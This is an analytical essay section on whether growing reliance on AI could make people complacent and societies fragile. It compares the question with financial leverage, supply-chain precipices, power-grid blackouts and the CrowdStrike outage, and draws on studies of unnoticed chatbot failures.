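*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used AI models to look for failures in 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, and found them in 63 per cent of the conversations. In 79 per cent of the conversations with failures, the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong.

A user who did not object may still have noticed the mistake. Most of the conversations were a single request and answer, so the record looks the same whether the user believed a mistake or spotted it and left. Among longer conversations, the share with no sign of trouble was 50 per cent, which is still high but probably a fairer guide. Potts and Sudhof also put 2,000 of the old requests to newer models and found that failures were much less common, but that the great majority were still invisible. The drop in failures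 is more informative than their invisibility, because each of these exchanges ended with the AI's answer and no user could object.

How much people notice seems to vary widely. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), a later study of about 21,000 conversations running up to July 2025, sorted users by how skilfully they worked with the AI. The most skilled ran into failures in 64 per cent of their conversations, and 59 per cent of those failures were visible in the user's reactions. For the least skilled, the figures were 24 per cent and 12 per cent. Multiplying each pair gives a visible failure in about 38 of every 100 conversations for the most skilled users and about 3 for the least skilled. If each conversation counts as one period in the belief rule, the most skilled users' perceived risk would average 38 per cent. The least skilled would go about 35 conversations between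 noticed failures and spend much of that time close to complete confidence.

The contrast comes partly from the method, because the AI model that graded users' skill gave credit for questioning and refining the AI's output. People who reacted to failures were therefore more likely to be rated as skilled. Even so, the objection looks much stronger for an experienced programmer than for someone who asks a question, reads the answer and leaves.

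Failures prevent complacency only if users remember them as well as notice them. At a learning rate of 0.1, a failure loses half its influence on perceived risk in about seven periods. That rate is an assumption, however, and only experiments can establish how quickly users become less careful after a real failure.

### Whether failures will stay common

Leading AI models still get some very easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions of a kind most people can answer in a minute or so, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers asked each model every question six times, then worked out how likely it was to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, or 16 times out of 16. The five best models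 were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but met the stricter standard for only 86 per cent of the groups on average.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so these figures do not give the error rate that an ordinary user would meet. They do show that the errors of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which was right 97.8 per cent of the time, recur on the same few questions. If its errors fell at random, it would give 16 correct answers in a row about 70 per cent of the time, but it did so 92.4 per cent of the time. Allowing it four tries at a question instead of one raised its chance of getting at least one right answer only from 97.8 to 97.9 per cent. When it gets a question wrong, a user who asks again to check will therefore usually get another wrong answer.

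About 73 per cent of wrong answers across the 18 models came from misreading an image, and in roughly 40 per cent of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. People did best on the visual questions, so someone who looks at the picture can easily catch such errors. But someone who asked the AI to avoid counting the mugs in a picture will see nothing odd about the answer 5 when the right answer is 4. Someone who uses AI only to draft contracts may never see it fail in this way.

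The errors are also becoming rarer. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, got 14.3 per cent of single tries wrong, and its successor, Fable 5.2, got 6.6 per cent wrong. On the stricter standard, GPT-6 Astra scored 83 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92 per cent. If similar progress carries over to everyday work, users who now notice a failure every five periods will move down the rows of the belief table, towards the long runs without a noticed failure that, according to the objection, never occur.

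A defender of the objection can answer that people respond to better AI by asking more of it. This would explain why programmers pushed back as often in September 2026 as in January, although the agents had improved. It also fits the finding that the most skilled users had more failures than the least skilled, since they set the AI much harder tasks. As long as people keep giving AI tasks it can barely do, they will keep seeing it fail. But they also give it routine work. A firm's staff may correct their coding agent every day on a difficult new product, while the same agent handles the firm's invoices for two years without a visible mistake. The coding failures will keep staff careful about the invoices only if they treat those failures as evidence about how the agent handles invoices, and after two good years they may reasonably stop doing so.

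The experiment by Anthis and colleagues also implies that reliance rises as errors fall, which is the first step of the argument that the objection is meant to block. Participants who saw a tool make one error bid over a quarter more for a chance to use it than those who saw five. Their bids rose by less than the tool's better record justified, however, which is not how complacent people behave. A 90 per cent chance of winning 50 cents is worth 45 cents on average and a 50 per cent chance is worth 25, so participants who expected the tool to do as well for them as in the demonstration should have bid 20 cents more after one error than after five. They bid only 6 cents more. Even people who expected half of their own prompts to fail for other reasons should have bid 10 cents more. But participants had no output to inspect until the study was over, so we cannot tell whether those who trusted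 the tool more would also have checked it less.

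## The objection that depending on AI is not like borrowing money

Even if AI becomes so reliable that people stop checking it and let their fallbacks lapse, a critic can still deny that anything like a financial crisis would follow. Minsky's borrowers were overconfident, but people are overconfident about many things without bringing down an economy. The critic argues that debt turned the borrowers' overconfidence into other people's losses, and that a company does not borrow anything by relying on AI.

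### What borrowing does to a loss

An investment fund might buy 100 in assets with 90 of borrowed money and 10 of its own. The 10 is its equity, the amount its owners would keep if it sold everything and repaid its lenders. If the assets lose 5 per cent of their value, the fund has 95 and still owes 90, so its equity halves to 5. Its assets have gone from ten times its equity to nineteen times. If its lenders allow no more than ten times, the fund can hold only 50 in assets and must sell 45 to repay debt. An investor who had bought the same assets without borrowing would also have lost 5, but could have waited for prices to recover.

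A fund that keeps its assets at ten times its equity must sell 9 of assets for every 1 it loses. Suppose such a fund loses 5 on a company that nobody else had invested in, but raises the required 45 by selling widely held shares, which lowers their price by 2 per cent. Ten other funds each hold 100 of those shares against 90 of debt. Each loses 2 and has to sell 18, so together they sell 180, four times the original sale. If prices fall in proportion, by another 8 per cent, each of these funds loses 6.4 of its remaining 8 in equity, even though none of them made a bad investment or lent the first fund money.

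Four features of debt make this possible. The fund owes a fixed sum, whatever its assets are worth. Its lenders can ask for repayment when money is hard to find. The fund raises the money by selling assets, which lowers the value of what other people own. And balance sheets are linked, because one party's debt is another party's asset. If the fund had lost 12 instead of 5, it would have had only 88 to repay 90, and its lenders, who may have borrowed too, would have lost 2.

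*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) traces every financial crisis to the same three weaknesses: high leverage, a scramble for safety when trouble starts, and a system so opaque that nobody knows whom to trust. The second and third could plausibly arise among users of AI, who might all rush to one rival service, or might not know which of their suppliers depend on the AI that has just failed. The dispute is about whether anything in AI use has the same effect as leverage.

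### How far reliance on AI shares these features

Meng's cognitive debt has no creditor and no fixed sum that anyone can demand. A programmer who could not rewrite the code an agent produced may remain unable to do so for thirty years, and nobody will demand repayment as long as the agent works. Meng also calls a person's skill the "collateral" for using AI, meaning that people with more skill get more out of it. But a lender can seize collateral, and may reduce the loan when the collateral loses value. Nobody cuts off an AI user whose skill has faded. Meng expects such a person to use more AI, since the employer's targets have not changed. The lack of a creditor therefore protects users from being ruined by a demand for repayment, but it also means that no lender limits how much they rely on AI.

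AI can become unavailable at a bad time, but credit is especially likely to, because the fall in prices that weakens a borrower also frightens the lender. A server fault is about as likely in a quiet week as in a crisis. Relying on AI is more like relying on credit when the problems are unusual. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that financial crises are rare and differ from one another, so an AI advising a central bank during one would have little relevant data to learn from and might still give confident advice. An AI that does well on familiar problems could fail its users when they most need help.

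When an outage ends, users can also usually go back to working as before, apart from whatever they lost to the delay. But a fund that sold 45 of its assets at the bottom of the market does not get them back when prices recover.

Forced sales are the feature of borrowing that is hardest to find in AI use. A firm that loses its AI has no reason to dump assets on a market, though it might have to buy services. If a thousand firms suddenly need people who can review contracts unaided, they will bid up those people's fees, and firms that never used AI will pay more too. Falling share prices force indebted funds to sell more shares, which pushes prices down further. But when lawyers' fees rise, firms postpone work that can wait and retired lawyers come back for a few months, both of which bring fees down again. A shortage of skilled people could therefore be long and expensive without making itself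 worse.

Firms that use AI form chains, since one firm's late work is another firm's missing input. A factory that receives no design drawings may have to stop production even if it uses no AI itself. But debt links firms more tightly than work owed does. A customer can often wait a week for drawings, use last year's, or do without some of them, whereas a lender who isn't repaid is short by the full unpaid amount.

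Reliance on AI thus forms chains, as debt does, and sometimes resembles debt in its timing. But it involves little that resembles a fixed sum owed or a forced sale, and the spiral in the example depended on both.

### How much worse debt makes a bust

Economic history partly supports the critic, because overconfidence about house or share prices has sometimes come with heavy borrowing and sometimes without it. Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015), in *Leveraged bubbles*, compared the two cases using records from 17 advanced economies between 1870 and 2013. They defined a bubble as a rise in inflation-adjusted prices unusually far above the country's trend, followed by a fall of more than about 15 per cent within three years. For the recession that followed, they checked whether bank lending had grown faster or slower than average in the good years before it.

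The table shows how far GDP per head fell short of its path in a recession without a bubble. The shortfalls are in percentage points, summed over five years, after allowing for growth, investment, inflation, interest rates and the trade position at the start.

| Bubble in | Growth of lending beforehand | Shortfall, 1870–2013 | Shortfall, since the Second World War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Below average | 11.1 | 4.3 |
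| Shares | Above average | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| Houses | Below average | 14.7 | 13.6 |
| Houses | Above average | 29.0 | 19.6 |

In a recession without a bubble, GDP per head was typically about 7 per cent above its previous peak after five years, but after a housing bubble with fast growth in lending, it had usually not regained the peak. Since the war, by the researchers' count, 7 of the 37 recessions that followed a bubble in shares alone involved a financial crisis, compared with 11 of the 18 that followed bubbles in both shares and houses.

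The critic's best comparison is the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, which Jordà and colleagues cite as a share bubble without much leverage. Investors badly misjudged a new technology and lost a great deal of money, but the collapse did not set off a banking crisis like the one that followed the American housing boom a few years later. If misplaced faith in a technology does limited harm even when people have put their savings into it, misplaced faith in a tool at work might do less.

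These figures are imprecise, however. The standard error on the shortfall of 29.0 is almost 13 points, nearly as large as the gap between housing bubbles with fast and slow lending. For share bubbles over the whole period, lending made only a small difference. But the pattern for housing held when the researchers left out the years between the world wars, and again when they left out the crisis of 2007–08.

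There is a larger problem with using this study against the comparison with AI. Jordà and colleagues compared booms with more borrowing to booms with less, and even the booms with less borrowing involved banks, mortgages and debts. Their results are good evidence that debt makes financial overconfidence more damaging, but they don't show whether an arrangement without a lender could magnify a loss in a similar way.

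### Commitments that assume the AI will be there

Accountants call one such arrangement operating leverage. A firm has high operating leverage when most of its costs stay the same however much it sells. An airline with leased aircraft and salaried pilots pays nearly as much for a half-empty flight as for a full one, so a modest fall in ticket sales can wipe out its profit even if it has never borrowed. Firms that reorganise around AI may be taking on similar commitments.

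Imagine a firm that prepares 200 tax returns a week. By hand, each employee can do 10, so it needs 20 people. With AI, each can do 25, so it needs 8. It pays each of them 1,500 a week and has other costs of 4,000. Its competitors have made the same change, and the price of a return has fallen from 200 to 100. The firm takes in 20,000 a week, spends 16,000 and keeps 4,000.

Now suppose the AI is down for a week. Working by hand, the 8 employees finish only 80 returns, even if they have forgotten nothing. The wages and the rent are due as usual. If the other 120 clients go elsewhere, the firm loses 12,000 in fees, which is three weeks' profit. If those clients agree to wait, the 8 employees cannot clear the backlog without overtime, because with AI they can do exactly 200 returns a week and 200 new ones arrive every week. A ninth employee would let the firm catch up in just under five weeks,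 but would cost 1,500 in every ordinary week, more than a third of the firm's profit.

The ninth employee corresponds to the safety margin in Minsky's account of lending. In a good year the position looks wasteful, and a manager who cuts it will report better results than one who keeps it. The firm also cannot easily return to its old way of working, because with 20 employees and a price of 100 it would lose 14,000 a week. Meng's model represents a version of this pressure as a penalty for anyone whose output falls below the average. Nobody incurs the penalty when everyone uses AI to the same extent, but the threat of it stops any one person from using AI less.

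Operating leverage is the fixed commitment that reliance on AI seemed to lack. Wages, deadlines and prices agreed in advance stay the same when the AI stops, just as a fund's interest payments stay the same when its assets lose value. Operating leverage may also make ordinary debt harder to repay, since a tax firm that earns 8,000 in a week when it expected 20,000 may well miss a loan payment.

But operating leverage does not produce forced sales. When the tax firm has a bad week, competitors that still have their AI and some spare capacity gain business. Deadlines are also often easier to extend than debts, particularly when a failure is so widespread that clients know who is to blame. The parallel supports the claim that failures become more damaging for firms that have reorganised around AI, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the economy generates a crisis of its own. A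 critic could also point out that airlines and steel mills have run on high operating leverage for generations without being seen as a special danger to society.

### A collapse that needs no debt

A stronger reply comes from research on supply chains. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) describes how a slight worsening of conditions can halt most production, even if the firms owe one another nothing.

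The model covers complex goods such as aircraft, whose makers cannot buy an engine off the shelf. Each firm needs several inputs and has a few possible suppliers for each. Any one supply relationship works with probability *x*, and can fail because of, for example, a strike or a misunderstood order. A firm can produce only if, for every input, it has a working relationship with at least one supplier that can itself produce. Those suppliers depend on their own suppliers in the same way, up the chain to firms that need no special inputs.

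If a share *r* of suppliers can produce, the share of their customers that can produce is

(1 − (1 − *xr*)ⁿ)ᵐ

where *n* is the number of possible suppliers for each input and *m* the number of essential inputs. Take two of each, and let relationships work 85 per cent of the time. In the first layer, where every supplier can produce, both suppliers of an input let the firm down 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25 per cent of the time. The firm gets that input 97.75 per cent of the time, and both inputs 95.6 per cent of the time. In the next layer, firms are buying from suppliers of whom only 95.6 per cent can produce, so the share drops to 93.1 per cent. The losses then shrink from layer to layer, and the share settles at about 86 per cent.

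At 84 per cent, it never settles. Repeating the calculation for different strengths gives the following shares of firms able to produce.

| Relationships that work | After 1 layer | After 5 layers | After 10 layers | With no limit on layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 96% | 90% | 87% | 86% |
| 84% | 95% | 87% | 83% | 0% |
| 80% | 92% | 74% | 42% | 0% |

In this case the threshold, which Elliott and colleagues call a precipice, is 27/32, or about 84.4 per cent. In a long enough chain, the share of firms that can produce drops from almost four in five just above the threshold to none just below it. This drop requires both long chains and more than one essential input per firm. With ten layers, going from 85 to 84 per cent lowers production by only about four percentage points, though going to 80 per cent still halves it. If each firm needs only one essential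 input, production declines smoothly as relationships weaken.

The firms in the model also choose how much to spend on strengthening their supply relationships. A planner acting for the whole economy would never leave those relationships near the edge, where a little extra spending would prevent an enormous loss. But each firm considers only its own profits, not the gains to its customers and their customers when it delivers reliably, so firms spend too little. Elliott and colleagues prove that, for a range of costs and profits, firms acting separately end up right at the edge.

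AI's effect on such an economy depends on how firms use it. If an AI service becomes a third essential input, and firms can choose between two providers of it, the same formula raises the threshold from about 84 per cent to about 90. An economy whose relationships work 88 per cent of the time would have been above the old threshold but would be below the new one. If AI instead gives each firm a third way of getting the two inputs it already needed, the threshold falls to about 65 per cent, so relationships could fail much more often before the economy reached it. The model also assumes that relationships fail independently, which would not hold if many firms used the same AI service.

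Elliott and colleagues have therefore answered the claim that a cascade requires debt, but their model does not show that stability breeds instability. Its firms do not become complacent, and a long calm does not bring them closer to the precipice. In the model, economies of middling productivity are fragile, while highly productive ones invest enough to stay clear of the precipice, so an AI that made production more profitable could make supply chains safer. The model's finding of fragility also does not apply to off-the-shelf parts, and a firm that can switch from one AI model to another in an afternoon is buying something close to one. The finding applies better to a firm that has spent two years building its operations around one provider's agents.

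### The money AI companies have borrowed

People may not go into debt to use AI, but the companies that provide it have very large debts. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that it makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice the 2025 figure and about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

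The Bank puts these companies' total debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, lists the companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, and says the total includes leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment. The total measures what the companies might have to pay, not expected losses. Some of the commitments support separate companies set up to borrow for AI projects, whose debts do not appear on the cloud companies' balance sheets.

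"Circular" financing means that companies in the industry fund one another's purchases. If a chip maker invests in an AI developer and the developer spends the money on chips, the chip maker records a sale even though no outside customer has paid. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such deals make it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

All four features of leverage are present here, and their effects have already appeared in mild form in share prices. In one week of November, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, some of which they soon regained. Morningstar reports that the Bank found hedge funds had amplified recent price swings by reducing their borrowing, with little effect on other markets so far. The Bank thinks that in a worse shock, investors who lost money on shares might also have to sell other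 assets, including government bonds. That would be the fund example from the start of this section on a global scale, and the sort of financial crash that Wray predicts.

A provider's financial failure matters to users if it ends the service, and bankruptcy alone need not do that. Suppose a provider takes in 100 a year from its users, spends 70 on running the service, and owes its lenders 50 a year. It is 20 short each year and will eventually fail. But whoever takes over the business can earn 30 a year by keeping it running and nothing by switching it off. The shareholders lose everything and the lenders lose a good deal, but the users may notice little change beyond the provider's name.

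If running the service costs 120, the provider has been selling below cost with investors' money, and when that money stops, a new owner has to raise prices, cut the service back or close it. Users who planned around the old price then face something quite like a called loan. Suppose the tax firm's AI subscription costs 1,000 a week. A fivefold price rise would wipe out the firm's whole weekly profit of 4,000, and it has already let 12 of its 20 employees go. The rise could easily come at a bad time, since investors tend to withdraw when credit is tight everywhere and the firm's clients are also short of money.

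How likely this is depends on which provider fails and why. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft have large incomes from other businesses and could run an unprofitable AI service for years if they chose to. A developer that sells little besides AI lacks that income. A price rise also gives more warning than an outage. Rival services and models that a firm can run on its own machines limit how much any provider can raise its prices, but they would offer less protection if the whole industry had been selling below cost, because every provider would then have to raise prices at about the same time.

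A crash in AI finance could also hurt firms even if their own AI provider survives and their AI keeps working. Elliott and colleagues list a small reduction in business credit among the shocks that can make a supply network collapse, because a few firms in every chain fail to get the loan they need to deliver an order.

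## The objection that societies already absorbed electricity and computing

Elliott and colleagues' supply-chain model applies to any economy whose firms depend on one another, with or without AI, and such economies have seldom come to a halt. Rich countries came to depend on electricity and then on computers. Most households could not heat their homes or pay for food for long without them, and hardly anyone maintains the older methods. Anyone who expects reliance on AI to end in a general breakdown has to explain why reliance on electricity and computers has not.

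### AI as a "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest version of the objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They class AI with electricity and the internet, which changed most of economic life, but over decades and under human control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later that year, they add that "normal" does not mean harmless or predictable.

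They argue that a new AI model takes time to have effects because somebody has to build a product around it, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work. A better model does little to speed up the later stages. They expect change to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. When they compiled about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, they found that most still relied on statistical methods several decades old.

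Their main historical example is the electric motor, described by the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly forty years. By David's figures, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts, which saved them little. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work, which required new buildings and new ways of training staff.

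This slowness matters to the dispute about reliance because a technology's early failures happen while society can still manage without it. People have time to learn what goes wrong, and they have often written safety rules as a result. Nineteenth-century steamboat and mining companies competed by neglecting safety, since passengers and workers were the ones harmed, until regulation held the companies responsible. After the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices, regulators introduced new automatic halts to trading. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same course. They expect the market to help somewhat, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

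They recommend resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, for the failures that still get through. Their measures include early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting and competition between AI providers. They worry about many applications sharing one model, and compare the risk to the worms that spread through Windows computers in the 2000s.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the economy but not of the risks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that its developers do not foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan point to computer security in a reply published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Software companies dealt with internet worms by paying outsiders to report flaws, testing their programs automatically and getting better at distributing repairs, without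 governments restricting computers. This exchange is mostly about people who misuse AI, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt anything. But the ability to recover would help against failures of any origin, including those that complacent users let through.

### From the blackout of 1965 to binding rules

The North American power grid shows how a society learns from failure. On 9 November 1965 a protective relay, a device that disconnects a line carrying too much current, cut off a heavily loaded line in Ontario. The power moved to neighbouring lines, which overloaded and disconnected in turn, and about 30 million people lost electricity. Three years later the industry founded the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote voluntary rules for running the grid.

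On 14 August 2003 another cascade cut power to 50 million people and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, according to figures cited by the economist Lynne Kiesling. A software fault had silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, so the operators did not realise that they were losing lines, some of which had sagged into overgrown trees. American and Canadian investigators found that companies had broken NERC's voluntary rules, and recommended making them compulsory. Congress passed the necessary law in 2005, and binding standards, backed by fines, took effect in 2007.

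Utilities also began installing sensors that show whether distant generators are drifting out of step, which engineers think happens shortly before a blackout. According to the article *The 2003 Northeast Blackout*, the eastern grid had none of these sensors in 2003 and about 100 five years later, but it still needed a couple of hundred more for full coverage.

This is the process that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and here it worked, but slowly. Binding rules came 42 years after the 1965 blackout, and only after another in 2003 that affected at least as large a share of the population. *Large Blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) estimates that the first affected 15 per cent of the American population and the second 17 per cent.

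### Whether large blackouts became rarer

Hines and colleagues also asked whether large blackouts became less frequent between 1984 and 2006, since two decades of better computers and control equipment might have been expected to reduce them. They counted any blackout that cut off at least 300 megawatts of demand or 50,000 customers. Because the grid was growing, they scaled older blackouts to demand in 2000, so a 300-megawatt blackout in 1984 counts as 498 megawatts. They also repeated the analysis without blackouts caused by hurricanes, ice storms, tornadoes and earthquakes.

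Hines and colleagues found no decrease in large blackouts. The median number of blackouts affecting at least 50,000 customers rose from 11.5 a year before 1998 to 23.5 a year afterwards, but much of the increase was among the smaller events, which utilities may have begun to report more fully. They therefore did not conclude that large blackouts were becoming more common. The study is a fair test of voluntary rules and better equipment, which did not make large blackouts rarer. But its records end in 2006, the year before the binding standards took effect, so it cannot show whether compulsory rules have made them rarer.

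The sizes of the blackouts matter as much as their number. Among blackouts above roughly 1,000 megawatts, the share that reach a size of *S* megawatts or more is about

(1,012/*S*)^1.2

A blackout ten times as large is therefore about 16 times as rare. If damage is proportional to size, blackouts of 10,000 to 100,000 megawatts do nearly two-thirds as much total damage as those of 1,000 to 10,000, although there are far fewer of them. A run of ordinary years can therefore be a poor guide to the average harm. Hines and colleagues estimated that a blackout of 186,000 megawatts, about three times the size of the one in 2003, has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any year. That is a long extrapolation from 23 years of records. In IEEE Spectrum's *Blackout Threat Unmitigated a Decade After the Northeast Went Dark*, the electrical engineer Ian Dobson predicted that large blackouts would keep recurring.

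### How good years can weaken a grid

An earlier paper, *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007), offers an explanation of why blackouts recur. In its computer model, demand for electricity grows, historically by about 2 per cent a year, and uses up the grid's spare capacity. Blackouts then lead engineers to strengthen the lines involved.

When a power grid has plenty of spare capacity, blackouts are rare, so engineers have little reason to strengthen it and growing demand uses up the spare capacity. Blackouts then become more frequent, and the repairs strengthen the grid again. In the model, the average line ends up carrying about 70 per cent of its limit. If demand grew 2 per cent a year and nothing was upgraded, a line at that level would reach its limit in 18 years. The grid settles close to the point where one failure can easily set off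 a large cascade.

Stability breeds instability in electricity supply too, even if no one forgets the last crisis, because spare capacity costs money and it usually takes blackouts to persuade people to pay for it.

The researchers then simulated operators who had become better at handling small problems. In this version of the model, overloads no longer knocked out lines when fewer than ten were overloaded. Small failures became rarer, but once the grid had adjusted, large failures were more frequent than before. Dobson and colleagues compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up so that a fire that escapes control grows very large.

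The simulation used a standard test network of 118 nodes and left out many of the ways real failures spread. Dobson and colleagues call it an open question how close real grids are to the balance the model predicts. *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*, by Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues, later tested the model on a far more detailed network representing the western North American grid. Even reproducing the sizes of past blackouts would not prove that success against small blackouts caused any particular large one. One of the two forces also weakened soon after the 2007 paper, because American electricity use barely grew for more than a decade.

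When the model is applied to AI, the question is whether small failures lead firms to maintain protection against large ones. A fallback that a firm keeps because of short outages would also help if the AI went down for a week. If the short outages stopped, the firm could still maintain the fallback through drills. Dobson and colleagues note that utilities also respond to near misses and simulated blackouts, though less intensely than to real ones.

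### The vulnerability paradox

The German Federal Ministry of the Interior adopted a similar idea as policy in its *National Strategy for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2009). The strategy warns that as supplies become more dependable, people develop "an absolutely fallacious sense of security", and a failure that does occur hits them harder. The ministry called this the "paradox of vulnerability" and wanted citizens and institutions to be better able to look after themselves during a breakdown. The strategy offers no measurements to support the claim.

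*Urban resilience in the making?* (Monstadt and Schmidt, 2019) draws on interviews with 48 experts and workshops with people from German utilities and crisis management. It concludes that local authorities and utilities had limited capacity to prepare for breakdowns. Few cities have experienced a major failure, so planners have to work from imagined ones and find it hard to defend spending on an event that may never happen. This supports the claim that reliable supply leaves people unprepared. But the study did not compare losses in places with more and less reliable supply, so it does not show how much more damage people suffer as a result of being unprepared.

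Even if the paradox is real, greater reliability can still reduce total harm. The average German customer loses power for roughly 12 minutes a year. If a country cut its outages from 100 hours a year to 12 minutes, total harm would rise only if each remaining minute did more than 500 times as much damage as before. The same trade-off applies to the office whose AI made fewer but more damaging errors.

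### Three recent failures

In February 2021 a winter storm froze power stations, wind turbines and gas wells in Texas just as people turned up their heating. To save the grid, utilities cut off customers in rotation. Some of those customers were gas facilities that supplied the power stations, so cutting them off reduced the fuel supply and made the electricity shortage worse. The grid operator later said the whole grid had come within five minutes of collapse. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the economic losses at $80 billion to $130 billion.

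After a similar freeze in 2011, federal investigators recommended protecting power stations and gas equipment against the cold, but Texas left most of this to the companies. The state required such protection only after the 2021 disaster.

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 began when voltage rose too high. Protection systems disconnected generators, which raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect. Within seconds, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all power. The Spanish government blamed a shortage of plants able to hold the voltage down that day, and said some plants with that duty had not done enough. Engineers restarted the system with hydroelectric stations and power from France and Morocco, and had restored nearly all of it by early the next morning. News reports linked at least eight deaths to the blackout, some from a home generator's fumes. Spain's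 main employers' federation estimated the cost at €1.6 billion.

A computing failure on 19 July 2024 reached even more places. The security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a routine update that made its software try to read a twenty-first item of data when only twenty had been supplied. Windows computers that installed the update crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had failed, fewer than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. About 97 per cent of the affected systems were working again within a week.

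Of the three, the CrowdStrike failure comes closest to Minsky's account. In its first review, the company said it had released the update partly because earlier updates of the same kind had gone well. It had not tried the update on a small group of customers first, as it does now. The Texas failure fits less well, because the state had seen the danger ten years earlier and had not acted on it. The investigators' findings in Spain concern equipment and rules, and give little sign that a long calm was to blame.

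### What it means to have absorbed a technology

None of these failures caused a general collapse, and that record deserves some weight. By a common statistical rule, if an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, its chance in each trial is probably below 3/*n*. If 30 rich countries have each depended heavily on electricity for 70 years without such a collapse, that is 2,100 country-years, so the yearly chance in each country is probably below about 0.14 per cent. The true limit is higher because neighbouring countries share grids, equipment and suppliers, and so are not independent. If all 30 countries counted as one case, the limit would be about 4 per cent a year, which is too high to be reassuring.

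Societies that have absorbed electricity are still harmed when it fails. People die in large blackouts, and the official counts may miss many of these deaths. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone.

Societies also pay every year for protection against such failures. Hospitals keep generators and test them regularly. Grid operators pay for power stations that stand idle most of the time, and companies store copies of their data in other cities. Rules often prevent managers from cutting this spending in good years. The lack of a collapse is partly due to these precautions, so it is not evidence that a society would do equally well without them.

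When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, again compared AI to electricity in 2026, Ridyard (2026) answered in *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?* that electricity comes with many regulations and safety procedures. Kapoor and Narayanan would probably agree. In their reply to Thompson, they concede that earlier transitions were not "smooth or painless", that American governments have done too little to build resilience, and that AI-assisted attacks put poorly defended hospitals, schools and power grids at real risk. Their use of the precedent suggests that societies can adapt if they invest in resilience, but gives much less support to the view that adaptation will happen by itself.

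### Whether AI is different

Critics of the comparison note that a power cut is obvious, whereas a wrong answer from an AI may look right. Defenders can reply that the faults behind a power cut are often hidden too. The Ohio operators in 2003 did not know that their alarms had failed, a danger Bainbridge had described twenty years earlier. Utilities responded with instruments that reveal hidden trouble. In the late 1990s, governments and companies fixed a hidden fault before it did much harm, by repairing old software that stored years as two digits and might have failed when 1999 became 2000.

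But people knew in advance when that fault would occur. When nobody knows where to look, a hidden error in software can do harm for years. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, many of them because an accounting system called Horizon showed shortfalls that did not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulators can usually trace a transport accident to a faulty product, but that researchers still argue over which harms social media has caused, and regulators have been slow to act on them. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Their precedent is therefore a good guide only where someone can easily check the AI's work against the facts.

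AI also differs from electricity in that relying on it may leave people less able to repair it. An engineer doesn't get worse at mending power lines by using electric light, but someone who has always diagnosed faults with an AI's help may struggle when the AI itself is faulty.

The grid does contain a dependence of this kind, although it involves machines rather than judgement. Most large power stations need electricity to start, so operators keep a few "black start" plants that can start on their own and restart the rest. A society could similarly keep some people who can work without AI. Such a reserve needs care, since more than half of the black-start units in Texas had trouble at some point during the 2021 freeze.

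Narayanan and Kapoor's more ambitious reply is that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. They admit that a person who must approve every decision tends to stop scrutinising them, and they prefer audits, monitoring and systems that default to a safe state. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI could not also learn to manage other AIs. If it did, AI might also take the jobs that were supposed to preserve human judgement, a change for which electricity offers no precedent and computing only a partial one.

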